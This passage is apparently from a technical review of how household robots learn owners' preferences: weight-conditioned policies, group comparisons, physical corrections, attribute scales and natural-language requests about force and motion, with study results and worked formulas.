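A policy can also take weights as its input instead of target scores. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) trained one for a simulated robot that searches houses for objects. At the start of each training episode, the program picked random weights for five properties, gave them to the policy and used them to calculate its reward, so the policy learned how to behave under many different weights. For a search at midnight while a child is asleep, the team suggest weights of 0 for saving time, 0.3 for exploring the house and 0.7 for safety. For someone late for a meeting, they suggest putting all the weight on saving time.

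The weights affected how often the robot succeeded as well as its style. When exploration had four times the weight of each other property, the robot took 159 steps on average and found the object in 68 percent of episodes. When safety had that weight instead, it took 52 steps and succeeded in only 50 percent. An owner who asks for a careful robot might not expect it to fail to find the object more often.

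*One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) points out that a policy that takes weights as inputs doesn't necessarily respond to them properly. It proposes separate tests of whether a property improves when its weight rises, whether other properties stay the same, and whether the robot still does its task without failing more often. For example, a kitchen robot could become gentler when the weight on gentleness rises, but fail the last test because it leaves more spills uncleaned.

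A single policy can handle many trade-offs without becoming worse at each of them. *PCHC* (2026) finds that a humanoid robot's adjustable policy is as effective as policies trained for fixed weightings. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for a four-legged robot that has to keep moving without dropping its load. However, this robot's policy gave efficient trade-offs only when protecting the load received at least 40 percent of the total weighting. Below that, another setting could do at least as well on both moving and protecting the load, and better on one of them.

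### Finding an owner's weights

Few owners could say what percentage of the weight to give gentleness. Hwang, Weihs and colleagues tried to infer the weights from a demonstration, overall comparisons or a written instruction. They also introduced group comparisons, in which a person watches two sets of trajectories and picks the set they prefer. The robot uses the same weights throughout a set, so it might hurry in one set and avoid obstacles in the other. Seeing several examples makes a general style easier to recognise and reduces the effect of a single lucky or unlucky attempt.

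The team measured how closely the inferred weights aligned with those chosen by experts. They also showed people two trajectories made for different situations, such as the midnight search and the late meeting, and asked which suited one of those situations better. The win rate is how often people chose the trajectory made for that situation, so guessing would give 50 percent.

| Source of the weights | Trajectories watched | Alignment | Win rate |
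|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ordinary comparisons | 100 | 0.36 | 55% |
| 500 ordinary comparisons | 1,000 | 0.90 | Not reported |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two | 100 | 0.94 | 65% |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five | 100 | 0.86 | 59% |
| One demonstration | None | 0.71 | 56% |
| One instruction, interpreted by ChatGPT | None | 0.61 | 60% |

Group comparisons made much better use of people's time. With 100 trajectories to watch in each case, groups of two gave an alignment of 0.94, compared with 0.36 for ordinary comparisons. Even ten times as many ordinary comparisons gave slightly lower alignment than the groups of two.

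The alignments for demonstrations and instructions are less impressive than they look. In several of the paper's examples, an expert gives 0.6 to one property and 0.1 to each of the other four. A robot that weighted all five equally would have an alignment of 0.71 with those weights. If the experts' weights for the test situations were similar, the demonstration did no better than equal weighting and ChatGPT did worse. ChatGPT's win rate of 60 percent still suggests that its weights partly reflected what people wanted. Even at the best win rate, 65 percent, people picked the other trajectory about a third of the time.

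The method assumes that an owner's weights never change and that a weighted sum can represent what they want. The experiments took place entirely in simulation, where the program could calculate every property exactly.

### When users disagree

If half of a kitchen robot company's customers want gentle wipes and half want fast ones, a single reward model trained on their overall comparisons will suit neither half. With property-level comparisons, the company could use everyone's answers to teach the robot to recognise gentleness and speed, and learn separately only how much weight each owner gives to each.

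Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, tackle the disagreement without asking about properties. Their method, PREC, sorts users into a few groups and trains one policy for each:

1. A network learns to represent the robot's behaviour from everyone's trajectories, without using any of their judgements.
2. The program starts with a small number of reward models and assigns each user to the one that best predicts their answers.
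3. It retrains each reward model, mainly on the answers of the users assigned to it. Everyone else's answers count a little, so that a group with few members doesn't rely on too little data.
4. It repeats the assignment and retraining, then trains a policy for each reward model.

They chose groups because a separate policy for every user would be hard to check for safety. In the United States, for example, powered exoskeletons for medical use need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. Individual policies would also have to learn from very little data.

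The team tested PREC on simulated walking robots with 30 scripted users, who each weighted three properties, such as stability and energy use, differently. Each user labelled 50 or 100 short trajectories as good or bad. With three or five groups, PREC gave users higher average satisfaction than either one policy for everyone or a separate policy for each user. It also did better for the least satisfied 30 percent of users. These results largely held when the team altered 16 or 28 percent of the labels to imitate human mistakes.

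Some users still got a robot that behaved poorly. On the simulated robot called Ant, average satisfaction was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.17 among the least satisfied 30 percent. The results also depend on how well the scripted users represent real ones. Every scripted user's label came from a weighted sum of the same three properties, whereas real people might care about different properties. Kim and colleagues plan to run tests with real people and physical robots next.

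### The same person, a different task

An owner's weights may not carry over from one chore to another. *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for Learning from Demonstration* (Hertel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a robot arm and household tasks, including putting a dish into a dishwasher and closing the dishwasher door. People demonstrated a task, then explored different ways for the robot to perform it. The options came from the Pareto front, the set of movements that can't get better on one property without getting worse on another. A first study with ten people checked this approach, and the main study had 20.

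Preferences differed between people and between tasks. A news release from ELSP, the paper's publisher, reports significant differences in how smooth people wanted the motion to be for different tasks. But people generally wanted smooth motion, and they wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had in their own demonstrations. Basu and colleagues had found a similar mismatch with self-driving cars. A robot that copies its owner's movements exactly may therefore copy a jerkiness the owner doesn't want.

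The study covered short tasks on one type of robot, and 20 people are too few to establish how much preferences vary in general. Still, its results are a reason not to reuse the weights from wiping a table when the robot starts loading the dishwasher. The robot could reasonably start both tasks with a preference for smooth motion, then use the owner's feedback to adjust it for each. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a related approach for robots that move around buildings. The robot stores rules about what its users want and combines them with the current situation to choose new weights, without retraining its policy.

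## Can people simply ask for less force or less motion?

An owner who sees a robot arm scrub too hard can say "press more gently", or take hold of the arm and lift it, without needing a second wipe for comparison. From a directional request like this, the robot can learn which property to change and in which direction, but not how much to change it or what to give up in exchange.

A request can carry more information than an overall comparison of two trajectories, which gives at most one bit. If the robot knows five properties, the owner can ask for more or less of each. That makes ten possible requests, so one request can carry up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. The owner also has to watch only one trajectory instead of two.

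### Pushing the arm

Most robot arms that work close to people treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way like a spring, then goes back to its planned path when the person lets go. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, instead treat a push as evidence that the robot's weights are wrong, and let the robot correct them in the middle of the task:

1. The robot plans the best trajectory under its current weights and starts to follow it.
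2. When a person pushes the arm, the program bends the planned trajectory smoothly in the direction of the push, keeping its start and end fixed. It assumes that the person would prefer this bent trajectory.
3. The program calculates every feature for both trajectories and adjusts the weights.
4. The robot plans a new trajectory with the new weights and follows it for the rest of the task.

The adjustment in the third step is simple:

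new weight = old weight + α × (feature on bent trajectory − feature on planned trajectory)

Here α sets the size of the step. Suppose the arm is carrying a cup too high and the owner pushes the arm down. The push lowers the feature for height by 0.4, but it also tips the cup, which raises the feature for tilt by 0.1. With α at 0.5, the weight on height falls by 0.2, as the owner intended. The weight on tilt rises by 0.05, so the robot also starts to learn, wrongly, that the owner prefers the cup tilted.

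Such accidents are hard to avoid on an arm with many joints. Bajcsy and the same colleagues proposed a remedy in 2018, which is to update only the feature that the push changed most. In the example, the robot would adjust the weight on height and leave tilt alone. The owner can still correct the tilt with another push. (The features need comparable scales for this to work, or the program will keep picking the one with the largest numbers.)

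The team first tried both rules on a simulated person who tended to accidentally pull the cup towards themselves. This person had to correct the robot at an average of 5.2 moments when it updated all the weights at once, and 3.6 when it updated one at a time. With a simulated person who pushed perfectly, the rules did equally well.

### Real people pushing a real arm

Ten people compared a robot that learned from pushes with one that only gave way to them. They had to correct the robot when it tilted a cup, carried it too high or carried it over a laptop. They used less force and spent less time pushing the robot that learned, and it came closer to the intended behaviour. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other robot, but they didn't find it any more predictable. One person noticed that after a hard enough push it seemed to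 "fall into another mode".

Twelve people then tried both update rules on an arm with seven joints. In one task the robot only carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. This is how updating one weight at a time compared with updating all of them:

| | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | No significant difference | Better |
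| Final cup angle | Better | Better |
| Final height above table | Worse | Better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |

People also felt they had to undo fewer of the robot's mistakes. But they didn't push significantly less or feel significantly more successful.

The worse result for height may come from the robot picking the wrong feature. If a person tries to lower the cup and the push lowers it by 0.2 but tilts it by 0.3, the robot updates only the tilt and learns nothing about height. When it updates every feature, it still learns something about height.

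In both studies, the researchers chose the correct behaviour and showed it to participants beforehand. The results therefore show that people can push a robot towards a known target, which may be easier than working out what they want while the arm is moving.

Pushing also seems a poor way to ask for less force, because the program has to calculate each feature for the bent trajectory, which the robot has never carried out. It can work out the height of a cup from geometry, but it would have to predict how hard a sponge would press. Losey and colleagues note that preferences about timing would need a different way of inferring what the person intended, so an owner couldn't easily push the arm into wiping more slowly either.

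### Turning a property up or down

Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022), in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, give the robot a scale for each property and let the user move along it:

1. The robot's developers rank recorded clips on each property, such as step size or softness of movement. About 200 labelled clips were enough for two properties.
2. A network learns to score clips on each property with the Bradley–Terry formula, much as Torne and colleagues' model later did.
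3. A reward model learns to favour trajectories whose scores are close to a given set of targets. This takes no further human answers. The program picks three clips, uses the scores of one as the target, and marks whichever of the other two is closer as the preferred clip.
4. The user watches a trajectory and asks for more or less of one or more properties. The program changes the targets and the robot tries again.

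The program looks for the right target by binary search. Suppose the gentleness scores of the recorded wipes run from 0 to 16. The robot starts in the middle, at 8. The owner asks for a gentler wipe, so it tries 12, and when they find that too gentle, it tries 10. Each request halves the remaining range, so after four requests the range is one point wide.

The team tested this on four simulated tasks, each with 20 target behaviours. The other method learned from overall comparisons and was limited to 500 of them. The average number of answers was calculated from successful attempts only.

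| Task | Requests: success | Requests needed | Comparisons: success | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car changing lanes | 95% | 4.0 | 100% | 162 |
| Arm lifting an object | 100% | 2.8 | 60% | 160 |
| Snake crawling | 85% | 4.2 | 5% | Not reported |
| Two-legged robot walking | 100% | 3.8 | 100% | 85 |

Halving accounts for most of this efficiency. An attempt succeeded if the robot came close enough to the target. The tolerance divided each property's range into roughly five to ten bands. Narrowing a range to a tenth of its width takes three or four halvings, about as many requests as the robot needed. When the team made the bands five to ten times narrower, successful attempts took seven or eight requests, which is also consistent with halving. But the success rate fell to between 55 and 80 percent for requests and between 5 and 35 percent for comparisons.

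The table leaves out the work of ranking the 200 clips. For a single owner, that work could cancel out the saving, but a company with thousands of customers would need to do it only once. The test also suited requests unusually well. Every simulated user wanted an exact amount of each named property, and a program worked out their answers without mistakes. Real people make mistakes, and binary search doesn't recover from them. If an owner who wants a gentleness of 6 sees a wipe rated 8 and mistakenly asks for a gentler one, the search rules out the right answer.

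Both this method and a variant had trouble near the ends of the scales. In one case, the program raised the target for step size from 18.51 to 18.62, but the robot's steps didn't get any longer, so the search got stuck. Guan and colleagues traced such failures to the reward model, because the scores were accurate even for extreme clips. The robot could recognise very long steps but couldn't reliably produce them on request. An owner who wants the gentlest possible wipe might run into the same limit.

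The variant learns from pairs of clips instead of using scales. In each pair, one property changes slightly and the others stay about the same. The variant then makes one such small change per request. Developers don't have to fix the list of properties in advance, but they do have to find suitable pairs. The variant succeeded in 55 to 95 percent of attempts and took 5 to 12 requests on average.

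Softness of walking was the closest to force of the nine properties tested, but the program measured it by how fast the robot moved and how fast its feet landed, not by force.

### Asking in ordinary sentences

Yang and colleagues let people type requests such as "move farther from the stove". The robot has to connect the words with a change in its behaviour, and for this the team placed trajectories and phrases in a shared space, where each is an arrow. The training data consist of pairs of trajectories, each with a phrase for how the second differs from the first. With φ for a trajectory's arrow and ψ for the phrase's, the penalty for a pair is:

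penalty = −log σ(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A))

Training therefore turns the phrase's arrow to point from A towards B. Suppose "move farther from the stove" has the arrow (1, 0), A is at (0.2, 0.5) and B is at (0.8, 0.4). The difference from A to B is (0.6, −0.1). Its dot product with the arrow is 0.6, which the model converts to a probability of 65 percent for the phrase. Moving B further to the right would raise that probability. The phrases in this stage only describe differences, so "move faster" is a correct label for a pair in which B is faster, even if the owner would rather have A.

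The phrase's direction was correct for 85 percent of new pairs in one simulated task and 83 percent in the other. So in about one pair in six, the robot would have treated a request for more of something as a request for less.

The simplest way to use the space is to search stored trajectories for the one whose difference from the current trajectory best matches the requested direction. This improved the robot's behaviour in simulation but didn't reach the best available trajectory. The program uses only the latest request, so the robot can return to a trajectory it was asked to change. For example, it might speed up when asked, then go back to its old slow trajectory when the owner asks for more distance from the stove.

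Learning a reward avoids this because the program keeps every request. It adds the phrase's arrow to the trajectory's arrow, which gives the position of an imaginary improved trajectory, and trains the reward model to score that above the original. It also uses the fact that the person could have asked for something else. If they asked for distance from the stove and not for speed, more distance was probably the bigger improvement. The full penalty has a part for each inference:

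penalty = −log σ(r(improved) − r(original)) − δ × average of log σ(r(improved) − r(alternative))

Here r is the learned reward, the alternatives are the trajectories that other phrases would have produced, and δ sets how much they count. Suppose the owner says "press more gently", and the reward model gives 1 point for a step towards gentleness and 2 for a step towards speed. The model already gives the gentler wipe a 73 percent chance of beating the original, but only a 27 percent chance of beating the faster one, so the second part of the penalty pushes the reward for gentleness up. Basu and colleagues' program learned something similar from answers about importance, but that required a separate question.

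The inference can be wrong when one fault is easier to see than another. If a robot wipes too slowly and presses too hard, its owner may ask for more speed because they can't see the force. The robot would then infer that speed matters more to them than force.

In simulation, requests taught the robot faster than overall comparisons did. As the robot received more comparisons, its reward model got better at predicting choices between pairs but worse at picking the best trajectory.

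### Fetching a spoon past a pan

*Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with a real robot arm in front of a kitchen set. The arm had to take a spoon from a hook on the wall without getting too close to a pan on the stove. Each study had ten participants, and the same ten people took part in the first two.

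In the first study, people watched one trajectory at a time and typed up to ten requests. They were mostly positive about the experience, but some were satisfied much sooner than others. The robot could choose from only 32 recorded trajectories, and the team suspect that none of these matched what some people wanted.

In the second study, each person gave 20 requests and 20 overall comparisons, and half the people started with requests. Average scores in a survey about the robot's learning were 23.9 percent higher for requests. After every five answers, people also rated the trajectories the robot had picked as best, and these ratings were significantly higher overall with requests. Each request took 11.3 percent less time than a comparison, including typing. The saving was modest even though requests involved watching half as many videos, presumably because typing took up much of the time.

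| Aspect | Satisfied with requests | Satisfied with comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

People answered as many requests as comparisons, and requests took less time, so the better results didn't come from asking more of people, as they might have in some of Torne and colleagues' tests. But the program picked the pairs for comparison at random, and informative pairs like those Bıyık and colleagues select might have narrowed the gap. The robot also needed 321 trajectories and nearly 500 sentences to build the shared space, and the researchers generated the labels from features they had written themselves. The participants rated their experience with machine learning at 4.1 out of 5 on average, so they weren't typical kitchen owners.

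In the third study, ten people made requests about trajectories that the program had either picked at random or chosen for the information it expected to gain. Survey scores were 8.31 percent higher with the trajectories chosen for information. The ratings of the robot's best trajectories also rose, but that difference could easily be due to chance. With 20 requests and only 32 trajectories, both methods must have shown people many of the same ones.

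People in these studies could ask for changes in speed, distance from the pan and skill at picking up the spoon, all of which they could see. None of the studies covered force.

### "A bit more pressure"

*TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026) tested requests about contact. A simulated arm wiped a table with a cloth, lightly or firmly. A real arm held one end of a T-shirt and folded it loosely or tightly while a person held the other end. The team recorded 30 demonstrations of wiping in five styles and 15 of folding in three.

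A network called an encoder compresses each demonstration into a single number, z, and the policy learns to imitate the demonstrations with z as an extra input. To imitate both light and firm wipes correctly, the policy needs to know which kind it is copying, so z comes to represent the style. A second penalty spaces the styles evenly:

penalty = (|zᵢ − zⱼ| − β × difference in behaviour between i and j)²

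The difference in behaviour is the average distance between the two demonstrations' sensor readings and positions at matching moments. Training also sets β. Suppose a medium wipe lies halfway between a light one and a firm one. If the encoder put the light wipe at z = 0, the medium one at 0.9 and the firm one at 1, a request for "medium" that led to z = 0.5 would produce a wipe only about 28 percent of the way from light to firm. The penalty moves the medium wipe's z towards 0.5.

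People's words are used only after training. A language model, GPT-4o mini, receives the two ends of the scale, a label for each end, the current value of z and the request, and returns a new value of z. It is instructed to move z by about 10 to 20 percent of the range for "slightly more" and 30 to 40 percent for "much more". If z is 0.6 on a scale from 0 (light) to 1 (firm), "slightly gentler" should give a value between 0.4 and 0.5. The robot therefore doesn't learn what its owner means by "slightly". If the demonstrations ranged from 2 to 22 newtons, even the smallest step would be about 2 newtons, whatever the owner had in mind.

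The team compared TacStyle with policies that receive the words directly. They tried seven target styles for wiping and five for folding, including some that weren't in the demonstrations, and measured how far the gripper ended up from where it should have been. The paper gives the errors only in a chart, but the order is clear:

| Method | Styles with labels | Error |
|---|---|---|
| TacStyle | The two extremes | Lowest in both tasks |
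| Words given directly to the policy | All | Close to TacStyle |
| Words given directly to the policy | The two extremes | Highest in both tasks |

The main benefit of TacStyle is thus that it needs fewer labels. It needed a label for only one demonstration at each end of the scale, while the other method needed labels for every style to do about as well. The penalty for even spacing made little difference in wiping but helped a lot in folding, where more of the arm's joints affect the style.

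The methods differed more when requests were repeated. The team started with the tightest fold and asked five times for the next to be folded "a bit more loosely than before", then started with the loosest and asked three times for a tighter one. TacStyle's folds changed step by step in the requested direction. The policy that received the words directly soon settled on one tightness, which was similar whichever direction was requested. Adding a description of the previous fold to the request didn't help. The network that encoded the words had encoded "more tightly" and "more loosely" similarly, perhaps because the phrases are so alike.

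These results are promising for gentleness, but neither task tested control of force itself. In the wiping task, the style was the height of the gripper, and a lower gripper pressed harder. In the folding task, the style was where the robot gripped the shirt. The errors were measured as distances, so they don't show how many newtons a request for "a bit more pressure" added. On a real table, the same height could produce a different force if the cloth were thicker or the surface uneven.

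Another language model wrote all the requests, with extra knowledge about the task, so the study did not test real people's wording. The single scale stands for pressure only because pressure was what varied across the demonstrations. If the firmer wipes had also been faster, an owner who asked for a firmer wipe would have got a faster one too.

### Vague words and invisible results

Requests work best when the owner can name what is wrong, the robot has a scale for it, and the owner can see whether the next attempt is better. Distance from a stove meets all three conditions. When the owner only knows that one wipe seemed nicer than another, it is better to ask which one they prefer overall.

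Many everyday requests don't name a property. Hirota and colleagues give the example "Be careful around that stove", which could mean moving farther away, moving more slowly or both. They suggest that a language model might use the situation to work out what the person meant. At the kitchen table, "be careful" could refer to the varnish or the fruit bowl, so the robot might do better to ask which.

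For force, the hardest part is knowing when to stop asking for less. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* notes that learning from corrections assumes people can accurately predict whether a correction is necessary. That seems doubtful when a robot is wiping a hard table with a sponge. An owner who can't see the force will probably stop asking when the wipe looks gentle, but it may only have become slow. The robot could show them the reading from its wrist sensor after each attempt, as Lyu and colleagues did for people comparing videos.

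### Asking for one thing and getting another

Even a clear request can have side effects. A gentler wipe may need more passes to remove the spill, so an owner who asks for less force may get more motion. If they then ask for less motion, the robot may press harder again. A program that treats each request separately could go back and forth for a long time. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) addresses the same problem when people correct a robot by pushing it, by having the robot consider how several corrections are connected.

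TacStyle can't yet handle a request such as "wipe firmly but slowly", because it has only one scale. Guan and colleagues let users adjust several properties in the same round, but the robot still needs a way to choose a compromise when it can't meet all the targets.

The owner's next answer can settle that. Suppose the robot follows trajectory A from pair 1, the owner asks for less force, and the robot responds with trajectory B, which is gentler but longer. The owner has now seen both wipes, so the robot can ask which was better overall without showing more video.
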